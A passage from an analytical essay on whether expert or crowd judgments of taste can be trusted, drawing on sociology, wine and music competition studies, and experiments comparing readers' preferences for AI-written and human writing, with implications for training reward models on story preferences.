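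His question about preferences is more interesting, because people can like a piece of music without any formal education. They chose their three favourites from sixteen works. About half of the manual workers chose *The Blue Danube*, but none of the university teachers and professional artists did. A third of those teachers and artists chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, compared with only 1% of the working-class respondents with the least schooling. Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue* was most popular among people between these groups, including 42% of technicians. The group of university teachers and artists had only 33 people, so its exact percentages are unreliable, but tastes in singers and painters followed a similar pattern across the sample.

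Schooling predicted these tastes best. Among people with equal schooling, family background mattered more in areas that schools don't teach, such as clothes and furniture. Bourdieu explained this by arguing that art is written in a kind of code. A listener who has never learned the code of a fugue hears a muddle. Someone who grew up with a piano in the house may have learned it so early that her taste seems innate. Bourdieu called this knowledge cultural capital because, like money, it is unequally distributed and benefits those who have it.

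Cultural capital benefits its holder only if other people accept that some works are better than others. That acceptance comes partly from consecration, in which a recognised body, such as a museum or an academy, confers value on a work. Bourdieu compared consecration to the change Catholics believe the bread and wine undergo in the Mass. He wrote that jazz and cinema were "still in the process of legitimation". He used "legitimate" to describe culture that a society accepts as worthy, which leaves open whether anyone has the right to impose it.

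Bourdieu left farmers and farm workers out of his main analysis because a preliminary survey had shown that his questions made little sense to them. Yet almost all of them still recognised the dominant culture as the one that counted. Public acceptance of critics' authority is therefore a poor guide to whether critics have the right to judge. People may defer to critics because they have read them and been persuaded, or because school taught them that their own taste doesn't count.

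None of this shows that the university teachers were wrong to prefer Bach. Most people who can follow a mathematical proof also learned how at school, and that doesn't count against the proof. A privileged childhood may explain why a listener hears the separate voices in a fugue, but the voices are there. Dismissing her verdict because of her background commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false.

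A follower of Bourdieu has a good argument that the origin of critics' agreement matters a great deal when people offer it as evidence that a work is good, as they often do in domains of taste. It doesn't matter where a mathematician went to school, because anyone who knows the rules can check the proof. But if a school would have taught its pupils to admire Bach whether or not the music was any good, their admiration is weak evidence of its quality. A hundred critics with the same education are also nearer to one witness than to a hundred. This argument doesn't show that Bach is overrated, but it gives anyone who relies on experts a reason to look for agreement among people who learned their taste in different ways.

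The survey covers one country in the 1960s, and tastes have shifted since. In the 1990s, the sociologist Richard Peterson found that highbrow Americans had come to like many popular kinds of music. Coulangeon asked whether Bourdieu's model had become obsolete (*Classes sociales, pratiques culturelles et styles de vie*, 2004). The particular works would certainly be different today, but the general lesson that taste varies with class is harder to dismiss, and it applies to the two stories about the neighbour. Bourdieu reported that working-class audiences disliked formal devices that kept them from getting involved with the characters, while educated audiences valued form for its own sake. A company that hires only literature graduates to compare drafts may therefore be favouring the taste of one social class, probably without intending to.

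### Two changes of judge

If institutions produce authority in taste, that authority should move when institutions change. The best-known case is French painting in the nineteenth century, which the sociologists Harrison and Cynthia White described in *Canvases and Careers* (1965). For most of the century, a painter's prospects depended on the Salon, an official exhibition in Paris. A jury dominated by members of the Academy chose the pictures, and medals at the Salon led to commissions. But the system had developed to serve a small profession, and the number of painters far outgrew it. In 1863 the jury rejected so many pictures that Napoleon III ordered a separate exhibition for them.

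In *Canvases and Careers*, the Whites argued that dealers and critics gradually took over from the Salon's jury. The jury judged single canvases, but a dealer such as Paul Durand-Ruel, who bought the Impressionists' pictures in quantity, needed buyers to believe in a painter's whole career. Critics helped by explaining what the painter was trying to do. The Impressionists helped too, by organising their own exhibitions from 1874.

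Danto described a closely related episode, the acceptance of the Post-Impressionists, as a change of theory. As long as people thought that painting should imitate the visible world, Van Gogh's distortions looked like incompetence. Once they accepted that a painter could create new forms, his pictures qualified as art, as did masks and weapons that had been in anthropological museums. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since dealers had a reason to want a theory that gave their customers a reason to buy.

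Museums now prize Monet above most of the painters who won medals at the Salon, but they inherited that taste from the dealers and critics who displaced the Salon jury. A follower of Hume who says that time has proved the jury wrong therefore can't cite the museums as independent evidence.

Shyon Baumann's *Intellectualization and Art World Development* (2001) examines why many Americans came to regard films as art during the 1960s, after decades of treating them mainly as entertainment. Some of the causes lay outside the film business. Television became the main mass entertainment, and many more Americans went to college, which enlarged the audience for difficult films. Within the film world, festivals and university courses gave films the kind of setting that other arts already had, and as the studios' hold weakened, it became easier to see the director as an artist.

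Baumann also examined film reviews from 1925 to 1985 in *The New York Times*, *The New Yorker* and *Time*. In the 1960s the reviewers began to write much more like critics of literature or painting, looking for meanings, comparing directors, and using more high-art vocabulary. Baumann argued that this gave educated people a way to take films seriously, as Becker's account would predict. It is hard to tell how much the reviews changed opinion and how much they followed it, since both changed at about the same time. Better films can't fully explain the change, because critics also raised the standing of Hollywood films made decades earlier.

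### Getting through the gate

Critics need other people to take their reasons seriously, but gatekeepers don't, because they decide which works reach an audience. An editor who rejects a novel doesn't have to convince its potential readers that it is bad, because they will never hear of it. In *Processing Fads and Fashions* (1972), the sociologist Paul Hirsch studied this kind of power in publishing, recorded music and film.

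Hirsch started from the uncertainty of these businesses. Record companies don't know which records will sell, so they release many more than can succeed and promote only some of them heavily. The records then have to get past a second set of gatekeepers, such as disc jockeys and reviewers, who work for other organisations, and the companies employ people to win them over. The public chooses only from the records that remain, so sales figures show only what people preferred among the records they had a chance to hear. Unlike a record company, which needs disc jockeys who may refuse to play its records, an AI company that ranks drafts with its own reward model has no outsider to persuade before a story reaches the user.

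*Quantifying reputation and success in art* (Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of gatekeeping in art. It reconstructs the careers of 496,354 artists from records of almost 800,000 exhibitions in galleries and museums and about 127,000 auctions, covering 143 countries from 1980 to 2016. To measure prestige, it builds a network that links one institution to another whenever an artist exhibited at the first and then at the second. An institution scores highly if it has strong links with other high-scoring institutions.

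A computer can solve for all the scores at once, even though the definition sounds circular. The results also matched other measures. Institutions with high scores tended to show artists whose work sold for high prices (a rank correlation of 0.88), and experts at Magnus, the company that supplied the data, gave those institutions better grades. One of the researchers ran Magnus, so its grades are not an entirely independent check.

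Fraiberger and colleagues then grouped artists by initial reputation, measured as the average prestige of their first five exhibitions. The high group's averages fell in the top 20% of institutions, and the low group's fell in the bottom 40%. Ten years after the fifth exhibition, 39% of the high group were still exhibiting, compared with 14% of the low group.

The gap was also large among artists who kept exhibiting. The researchers looked at 31,794 artists born between 1950 and 1990 who had exhibited at least ten times. Of the 4,058 who started high, 58.6% stayed at prestigious institutions to the end of their recorded careers, and only 0.2% finished in the bottom group. Of those who started low, 10.2%, or 240 people, finished at the top. The highest prices galleries asked for the work of artists who started high averaged $193,064, compared with $40,476 for the others. Auction houses sold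 the high starters' work 4.7 times as often.

These differences could arise because early shows lead to later opportunities, or because galleries are good at spotting talent. ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) makes this objection and adds that more of the same data wouldn't help, since showing that successful artists had early success doesn't explain why they had it. The critical step comes before the first exhibition, when somebody decides whose work to show, and the data don't include the work that nobody showed.

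Fraiberger and colleagues found that artists from some countries were much more likely to start at prestigious institutions. If talent is equally common in every country, as they assume, this suggests that access depends on more than talent. The difference could also reflect differences in art schools, though, and it doesn't show how much a good start helps any particular artist. They also built a model that predicts the prestige of an artist's next exhibition from the average prestige of the artist's past exhibitions and from where other artists went after showing at the same institution. The model reproduced the overall pattern of careers without any information about the art itself. But if gallery owners do recognise talent, past prestige would partly reflect it, so the model can't settle how much talent matters either.

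To make the art world fairer, Fraiberger and colleagues suggest that prestigious institutions could give some places to neglected artists by lottery, or choose works without knowing who made them. A lottery would also test whether an early show itself helps an artist's career, because the winners could be compared with equally qualified artists who lost the draw. Until somebody runs one, it would be unwise to treat an artist's exhibition record as a pure measure of quality, or to assume that the gatekeepers' choices are worthless.

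### Museum habits in front of a chatbot

Institutions also influence how people look at things outside them. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that people judge the output of generative AI with habits they learned from art in museums. A museum visitor typically reads the label to find out who made a picture and in what circumstances, and treats the picture as a product of that time and place. She also expects it to express something true of all human beings. Hullman and colleagues think these habits feel natural, but that museums and art critics taught them to people over time.

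Hullman and colleagues' main example is an article by Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Somebody had asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to explain in Hofstadter's voice why he wrote the book. He found the result vague and empty, and contrasted it with his actual reasons. Hullman and colleagues are interested in the standard he applied, that writing should report real experience and have an authentically human quality that nobody can quite define. They don't dispute his verdict on the text.

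They warn that if people assume from the start that machine-made work lacks something essential, no example can change their minds, and studying the work closely becomes pointless. An undefined quality also gives power to whoever claims to detect it. In their view, the critic's power to decide what a work means has grown over the history of art, and taste has mattered most when people felt threatened by new ways of representing the world.

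The essay offers an interpretation and doesn't test it on readers. Some of the habits it describes may be reasonable. Someone who reads a memoir of grief has good reason to care whether the author lost anyone. The widower's story is fiction, and a reader could enjoy it without thinking about its author. But a reader who likes to imagine the loss that led someone to write it will be disappointed to learn that a model wrote it. Hullman and colleagues expect such reactions to change as the technology does, because new forms of art have changed people's standards before. If they are right, a company that trains a model on today's verdicts would be preserving a standard that its users may later give up.

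## How far can expert judges be trusted?

Hume thought people could find out who the good judges are by investigating, as with any other question of fact. Researchers have since done some of this by giving experts the same thing to judge more than once, comparing prizes with later reputations, and asking experts and untrained people about the same works. How well the experts do depends a good deal on whether they are tested individually or as a panel.

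### The same wine three times

Wine is convenient for testing experts because judges can't tell by looking that they have already scored the wine in their glass. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

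Wine judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about the ones they liked. Somebody would have to test whether the same is true of stories. If it is, an expert's rejections deserve more trust than her choices between two good drafts, which preference learning relies on heavily.

Judges look better when they are tested only on whether they keep the wines in the same order. A judge who gives every wine two points more in the afternoon than in the morning has changed all her scores but none of her preferences. A research summary from UC Davis describes a study that measured consistency of scores and consistency of order separately. Two thirds of its judges were reliable in the sense that their two sets of scores rose and fell together. This kind of reliability matters most for reward models, since they learn from comparisons. But the study counted a judge as reliable if the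 match was too close to be luck, and a third of the judges failed even this weak test.

### Who plays first

Some music competitions choose the pianists' playing order at random. The order then has nothing to do with how well anyone plays, so over many competitions it should make no difference to who wins if the judges assess only the playing.

At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium, one of the most demanding in the world, twelve pianists play in the final over six evenings, two each evening. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that pianists who appeared first were less likely to get a top rank, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, adds that the first pianist each evening was also at a disadvantage.

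The likely cause is that the finalists play a new concerto, composed for the competition, which they have a week to learn and the jurors have never heard. Ginsburgh suggests that the jurors become less severe as they get used to the score. If he is right, they may have heard each performance accurately but judged it against a standard that shifted during the week. A rater's standard may shift in the same way over an afternoon of reading forty versions of the neighbour story. Shuffling the order for each rater would spread the error evenly over the drafts, but it wouldn't make any one rater more accurate.

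The jury's ranking also affected careers. Highly ranked pianists go on to have more success, but this might only mean that better pianists get better ranks. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, used the draw for playing order to separate the two explanations. Suppose two pianists are equally good, but one has to play on the first evening and ranks lower as a result. If pianists in her position also have less success afterwards, their rank must have caused some of the difference. Data on 132 finalists from eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991 showed this pattern. In Ginsburgh's version of the analysis, each higher place in the ranking raised a pianist's rating by about 2.4 points on a 48-point scale of music critics' opinions. That figure is uncertain because the analysis assumes that gender, like the draw, affects a career only through rank, and gender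 could easily affect it in other ways.

The critics' later opinions therefore partly reflected the luck of the draw, perhaps because the critics remembered the result or because winners got more chances to improve. The jury's ranking agreed with those opinions, but this agreement doesn't prove that both simply recognised talent.

### Prizes and later reputation

Ginsburgh also applied a short version of the test of time to films and novels. For each year from 1950 to 1980, he compared the Oscar winner for best picture with three lists of the greatest films that American critics and film professionals drew up in the late 1990s. Of the 31 winners, 20 were on at least one list, but only about a quarter were on all three. In 18 of the 31 years, the winner was not the film with the best later reputation. *Singin' in the Rain* is on all three lists, but the Academy didn't nominate it for best picture.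 That year's winner, *The Greatest Show on Earth*, is on none of them.

Ginsburgh concludes that awards are poor predictors of lasting quality, which seems a little harsh on the Academy. Choosing at random from the five nominees each year would have picked the single best film about six times in 31 years, even if that film had always been nominated. The Academy picked it 13 times. But an Oscar keeps a film in circulation, which should help it get onto later lists, so the award itself may have caused some of those successes. The Golden Globes did worse, with 45 of 65 winners appearing on none of the lists.

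The Booker Prize for novels is harder to defend. Ginsburgh counted the editions of each novel that won or was shortlisted from 1969 to 1982, including only editions published between 11 and 20 years later. Only three of the 14 winners had more editions than every rival on their shortlist, and another two tied. A shortlist had four to six books including the winner, so choosing the winners at random would also have produced about three. Ginsburgh had no sample of novels that missed the shortlists, so the juries may still have been good at drawing them up. He suggests that experts might earn a better reputation by naming five nominees without ranking them.

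### Why a panel does better than its members

Psychologists who study creativity have viewed experts more favorably. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, in which a product counts as creative to the extent that appropriate judges, working independently, agree that it is. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that appropriate judges are people familiar with the product's field. They get no explicit criteria and don't have to know why they rate a poem highly. In a later article, Jeffries reports that three decades of studies have mostly found satisfactory agreement among judges across a wide range of fields. For example, thirteen experts agreed very closely about the creativity of 103 stories and 102 poems by American eighth-graders. Cseh and Jeffries write in *A scattered CAT* that researchers regard the technique as a "gold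 standard", although procedural choices affect its reliability.

These results are easier to reconcile with the wine test than they look. Studies of this kind usually report how reliable the panel's combined rating is, and averaging cancels many of the individual judges' errors. The standard formula is:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose the ratings of any two judges correlate at only 0.3 on average, so that one judge's ratings are a poor guide to another's. The average of three judges' ratings then has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of thirteen judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.85. This means that the average ratings from two panels of thirteen similar judges would correlate at about 0.85. AI researchers often ask only three people about each pair of drafts.

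The formula doesn't account for why the judges agree, so a prejudice that all thirteen share raises r and makes the panel look more reliable.

### Juries, audiences and backers

One way to look for prejudices that experts share is to ask other people about the same works. Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, did this for theatre, where they thought experts and the public might well want different things. They compared the public's funding decisions on proposed productions from the largest crowdfunding site with those of a panel of national experts. The two groups agreed to a significant extent. When they differed, the crowd was usually willing to fund a project that the experts might have turned down. Such projects turned out no worse than the ones that both groups supported.

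The experts' extra caution therefore had no visible benefit. But the outcomes cover only projects that the crowd funded. A play that the experts loved and the crowd ignored may never have been staged, so nobody can say whether the experts were right about it.

*Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) compares the jury's first-prize winner with the audience's vote for favourite in 370 classical music competitions held between 1979 and 2021. Juries and audiences heard the same performances and picked the same finalist 38% of the time. The average competition had between five and six finalists, so they would have agreed about 18% of the time by chance. Agreement was highest for conductors, at 75%, and lowest for pianists, at 27%. In about one in seven competitions, the jury did not rank the audience's favourite at all.

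After allowing for experience and past wins, women were about 4 percentage points less likely than men to win the jury's first prize, and musicians from the host country were about 8 points less likely than foreigners. Asmat and colleagues do not call this proof of prejudice, because there is no objective measure of how well anybody played. But neither gender nor nationality had a clear effect on the audience prize, so if the women and the local musicians did play worse, the audience does not seem to have noticed.

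Winning the audience prize also predicted success in later competitions, at least in some analyses, while winning the jury's first prize did not. This is odd, because juries decide the later competitions too. It may be because the most successful first-prize winners stop competing, which would leave the less successful ones in the data. Most people in these audiences are devoted concertgoers, and some are musicians' agents or concert organisers, so they are far from average listeners.

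Asmat and colleagues report that Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005) found that running order affected expert panels less than it affected television voters in the national competitions that choose Eurovision entries. But appearances may sway experts as well as novices. The magazine The Strad describes an experiment by the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay, with 1,164 novices and professional musicians, which suggested that what judges see at a competition matters more than what they hear.

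### Twenty-eight writers and 516 readers

Researchers can have people judge prose without revealing anything about who or what wrote it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a study they have since revised, to compare experts and general readers as judges of AI writing. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific.

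The 28 writers also wrote the human excerpts in the contest. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf and Han Kang. For each one, the writers had 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, an outline of the content, and as much time as they wanted. Three language models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions.

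The researchers also fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, training each one further on the complete works of a different living author. Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In separate trials, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer imitation. Three experts and about twenty general readers judged each pair, producing 10,920 judgments, of which 1,440 came from experts.

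Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are above 1 when readers choose the AI text more often and below 1 when they choose the human text more often. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, which makes the preference look larger than it is. If readers choose the AI text 58% of the time, its odds are 58/42, or 1.38, and the human text's odds are 42/58, or 0.72, so the ratio is about 1.9. The table gives the odds ratios, with the approximate share of choices that went to the AI text in brackets.

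| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Imitation of style, prompted AI | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Imitation of style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models were given only a prompt, experts thought the human excerpt was better written almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI excerpt. Two companies testing the same model could therefore have disagreed about whether it wrote well just because one hired MFA graduates and the other recruited readers on Prolific. The experts' verdict would have been a poor predictor of what general readers would choose. The odds ratios can't settle whether it should have overruled those readers, because that is a question about legitimacy.

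Once the models were fine-tuned, the experts came to prefer the AI excerpts on quality, though not by much. Allowing for sampling error, their preference could be between about 52% and 63%. The comparison was also a little uneven, since the models had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers had 20 passages plus whatever they had read before.

The experts agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. On the quality of prompted writing, kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. If both options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.41 means that two judges agree about 70% of the time, and 0.08 means about 54%. In an earlier study, 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 poems. The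 non-experts agreed little among themselves, and their ratings did not match those of the experts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to the diversity of ordinary taste. They excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and checked whether people's written reasons fitted their choices, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. The general readers also leaned consistently towards the AI, which careless clicking wouldn't explain.

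### What the experts disliked

Clichés were part of what put the experts off. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose a text the more machine-like Pangram rated it, while general readers showed no such aversion. The researchers estimated that the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the experts' aversion to such texts before fine-tuning, and for a share indistinguishable from zero afterwards. Adding two other features of style raised the figure before fine-tuning to only about 25%, so clichés alone don't explain why experts and general readers differed, and most of what the experts were reacting to remains unidentified.

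The experts' agreement about quality rose from 0.41 with prompted models to 0.67 with fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning removed most of the chatbot manner, at least as far as Pangram could tell, and the experts' choices then split fairly evenly between people and machines. A shared habit of recognising that manner and marking it down might explain why they agreed about the prompted excerpts, but it can't explain why they agreed more closely once the manner was mostly gone. They must have had some other standard in common.

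The results may not extend far beyond the experiment. A 450-word excerpt can show a writer's voice, but not whether the writer can sustain a plot or write a convincing ending. The models are also old, so the experts' low opinion of prompted AI writing may not apply to current ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to a blind quiz that The New York Times ran in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, but the quiz doesn't show what experts would have preferred. All 28 experts also had the same kind of training in the same country. They never judged their own excerpts, but they judged each other's, and some may have favoured a style they knew from class.

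### Phrases that don't quite fit

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how experts and crowds judge individual phrases. They first paid 26 professional writers to read short passages by people and by language models. The writers judged whether each selected phrase made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. "Even when you're here, you're not here", by a human author, counted as creative although its wording is ordinary. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is new, but the writers judged that it didn't fit its context.

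Saakyan and colleagues then had GPT-5 look for original phrases and ill-fitting ones in two existing sets of comparisons. In one set, three expert writers had chosen between MFA writers' and language models' imitations of famous authors. In the other, visitors to Arena had chosen between texts by two models. The experts tended to prefer passages with more original phrases, and so, less clearly, did the Arena visitors. The visitors also tended to reject passages with more ill-fitting phrases, but the experts' choices showed no such pattern. Taken at face value, this means that ill-fitting phrases bother experts less than ordinary readers.

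The evidence that experts mind ill-fitting phrases less than the crowd does is thin, though it would fit the common idea that experts tolerate more risk. GPT-5 was bad at finding the phrases that professional writers marked as ill-fitting, so the experts may have disagreed with it about which phrases were odd. It scored about 13.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where random guessing scored 2.3. The texts also differed between the two groups, because only the experts' set included human writing. The gap between the groups could also be chance. The estimated effect of ill-fitting phrases was −0.26 for the crowd and −0.05 for the experts, and the difference of 0.21 is smaller than its standard error, which works out at roughly 0.26.

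The professional writers may have agreed little more than chance would predict about which phrases were original. Their average kappa for originality was 0.78, but they marked only about 7% of the phrases as original, and Saakyan and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives high scores when so few are marked. Writers who each marked 7% of the phrases at random would score about 0.74. Experts may thus agree about which passage is better and still disagree about which phrases make it better, much as Hume's critics all praised elegance but meant different things by it.

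### Perception or schooling?

The 28 MFA writers may agree because they have learned to notice what is in a text, as Sancho's kinsmen noticed the iron and leather in the wine, or because their teachers passed on the same preferences. Either cause would produce a high kappa and could also make an expert consistent when she judges the same pair twice.

Shared schooling would matter most for large panels. If the errors of n judges correlate at ρ, the judges provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred judges provide about as much information as three independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the equivalent number to four. If a company trained a reward model on such experts' edits, it would spread their shared errors along with their skill.

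The same schooling also influences what gets published. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their choice of experts by noting that 17 of the 20 young writers The New Yorker singled out in 2010 had an MFA, and that a leading literary agent looks favourably on writers with the degree. This is good evidence that the experts resemble the people who run American literary publishing, so later prizes and reputations are not an independent check on the experts' judgment.

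The blind results count against the crudest version of the schooling explanation, that experts favour members of their own profession. Once the clichés were gone, these writers chose the machine's excerpt over a colleague's more often than not. But they may still have been rewarding a style that MFA programmes teach. The fine-tuned models were trained on authors such as George Saunders and Marilynne Robinson, whom writers in those programmes probably read with particular care.

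The most direct test would be to give the same blind pairs to experts who learned their trade elsewhere, such as editors of crime or romance novels, self-taught novelists, or critics from Lagos and Seoul. If they agreed with the MFA readers about as well as the MFA readers agree with each other, shared schooling would be unlikely to explain the agreement. If they agreed much less, the MFA readers' taste might still be more than convention, since each group could be noticing things that the others miss. But a company that relied on one group would have to specify which kind of expert it meant.

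Researchers could also alter the texts. In one version of the story about the training dummy, the narrator's flat could move from below the neighbour's to above it halfway through. In another, a new last sentence could tell the reader what to feel. The moving flat is a mistake by almost anyone's standard, and a perceptive reader should catch it wherever she studied. The new last sentence breaks a rule of creative writing classes, but plenty of admired novels end that way. An expert who misses the change to the flat and marks down the last sentence is probably applying what she was taught.

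An experiment with general readers could also help settle whether an expert's preference reflects something in the text. Some readers would read an expert's reasons for preferring one excerpt, reread both excerpts, and choose again a month later. Others would do the same with equally confident reasons made up for the opposite choice. If the expert's reasons changed more minds and the changes lasted, she was probably pointing to something in the text. If the made-up reasons worked just as well, the readers were probably deferring to a confident tone. Chakrabarty and colleagues already have some of the material, because they asked every reader to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

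## What does a crowd's vote measure?

A company that worries about its experts' shared schooling can ask the public instead. Public votes are cheap and sometimes free, like the Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues used. A crowd can include people of many ages, countries and social classes, and a clique would find it hard to control the result. Twenty friends who admire the same novelist could control a panel of 28, but they would barely affect a vote of 10,000 people.

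Most stories are meant for ordinary readers, so crowds also have a claim to judge them that experts lack. The claim is strongest when the voters are the people who will read the result. It is weaker when a company pays strangers on Prolific to choose on its users' behalf, because the users chose neither those strangers nor the critics.

General readers agree with each other only slightly, though averaging many readers' choices can still give a reliable result. If two readers' choices correlate at 0.08, roughly the level in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the formula for averaging judges gives a hundred readers a combined reliability of 0.90. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that most readers share, so a larger crowd reproduces that bias more consistently.

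### Pictures people have met before

The psychologist James Cutting suspected that people like famous paintings partly because they have seen them so often. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, Cutting (2003) took 66 pictures associated with the painter Caillebotte, who bought his friends' work when they had few other buyers. He matched each with another picture by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant then found 4,232 reproductions of these 132 pictures in 980 books in Cornell University's libraries. He used each picture's count to estimate how often people would have seen it.

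When 166 Cornell students were shown pairs of pictures, they preferred the more often reproduced one 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they can't often have been knowingly voting for a famous work. Students who had taken an art history course showed the same preference as those who hadn't. These results fit the mere exposure effect, a laboratory finding that people come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even when they don't remember seeing them.

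But better pictures might get reproduced more often, and the students might have noticed the quality. Cutting tested this explanation on children aged six to nine, who had probably seen few of the paintings. They chose the more reproduced picture 51% of the time. He also showed a different class of students some of the paintings at the start of 21 lectures, for about two seconds each and without comment. Over the term, they saw the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, they chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% among the earlier students who had judged the same pairs.

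Six extra seconds of looking eliminated the advantage. Cutting concluded that exposure alone could explain his results. That probably goes too far, because exposure can cancel a preference without having caused it, and children may lack the practice that Hume thought a judge needs. The paintings in each pair were also probably close in quality, so the experiment doesn't show that a few glimpses would make people prefer a bad painting to a good one. But raters in preference learning often compare outputs of similar quality too, such as two fluent drafts by the same model, and a slight preference for the familiar could decide many of those votes.

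In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) asked whether exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. They used landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, who was loved by the public but not by critics, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. After repeated exposure, people liked Kinkade's pictures less and Millais's more, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* In a later summary in *Bad Art*, Meskin is more cautious, writing only that exposure to bad art "may decrease" people's liking for it.

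The experiment used only one painter on each side, so it can't separate quality from the other differences between Kinkade and Millais. People may tire of glowing cottages sooner than of bare trees. The choice of pictures was also somewhat circular. Meskin and colleagues had considered other paintings as examples of bad art but dropped them after growing fond of them, reasoning that bad pictures should have become less likeable. Still, if repeated viewing lowers people's opinion of some works and raises it of others, their first vote is a poor guide to their later opinion, and preference data consist almost entirely of first votes.

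### Poems that make sense at once

Readers may also reward work for being easy to understand. The best-known evidence comes from Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, which tested poems by ChatGPT 3.5, a model already surpassed by newer ones when the study came out. They chose five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, excluding each poet's ten most popular. They compared these with the first five poems that ChatGPT wrote in each poet's style. In one experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether a person or a machine had written each poem, and they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance.

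Another 696 people rated five of the ChatGPT poems and five of the human poems on fourteen qualities, each on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT's poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and each of them outscored every human poem. Their biggest advantage was in rhythm. Originality was the only quality on which they had no clear lead.

Porter and Machery think the machine's poems won because readers could follow them. The imitation of Sylvia Plath was plainly about sadness, whereas T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. When people in the guessing experiment explained their answers, they complained in 144 explanations that a human poem didn't make sense, but in only 29 that a machine's poem didn't. About nine in ten of these people read poetry a few times a year at most.

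The explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary a poem's difficulty while keeping everything else the same. ChatGPT's poems were also much more likely to rhyme throughout (89% against 40%), and some readers may just like rhyme. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, gave the opposite verdict on the poems. He and the raters may both be right about what they were judging, since a banal poem can be pleasant to read once.

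Later results suggest that readers' liking for AI writing was not limited to that model or to poetry. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study also leaned towards prose by newer models, as did a small majority of readers in The New York Times's quiz. Nobody has shown that ease of reading explains those preferences too. Ease is a merit in some kinds of writing, such as a birthday card verse, which should make sense the first time because nobody will study it. But readers might get much more from a poem by Eliot after a week with it, and Porter and Machery asked each person only once.

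### The most likely joke

Familiarity and ease both favour text that resembles other text. Researchers can measure the resemblance with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of writing but has had no further training. Text that such a model finds probable is typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a bias towards typical text in HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and for helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Leaving out random error, their model of a rating is:

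r = r_true + α × log p

Here r_true is how well the answer does its job, p is the probability the base model assigns to the text, and α is the strength of the bias. If typicality made no difference, α would be zero. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical answer may also have been clearer, which is a good reason to find it more helpful. HelpSteer also consists of general chatbot answers, so it offers only indirect evidence about how people judge stories.

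A modest bias can still narrow a model's output a great deal, because training amplifies it. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, the model that best balances score against penalty gives each text a probability proportional to:

p^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

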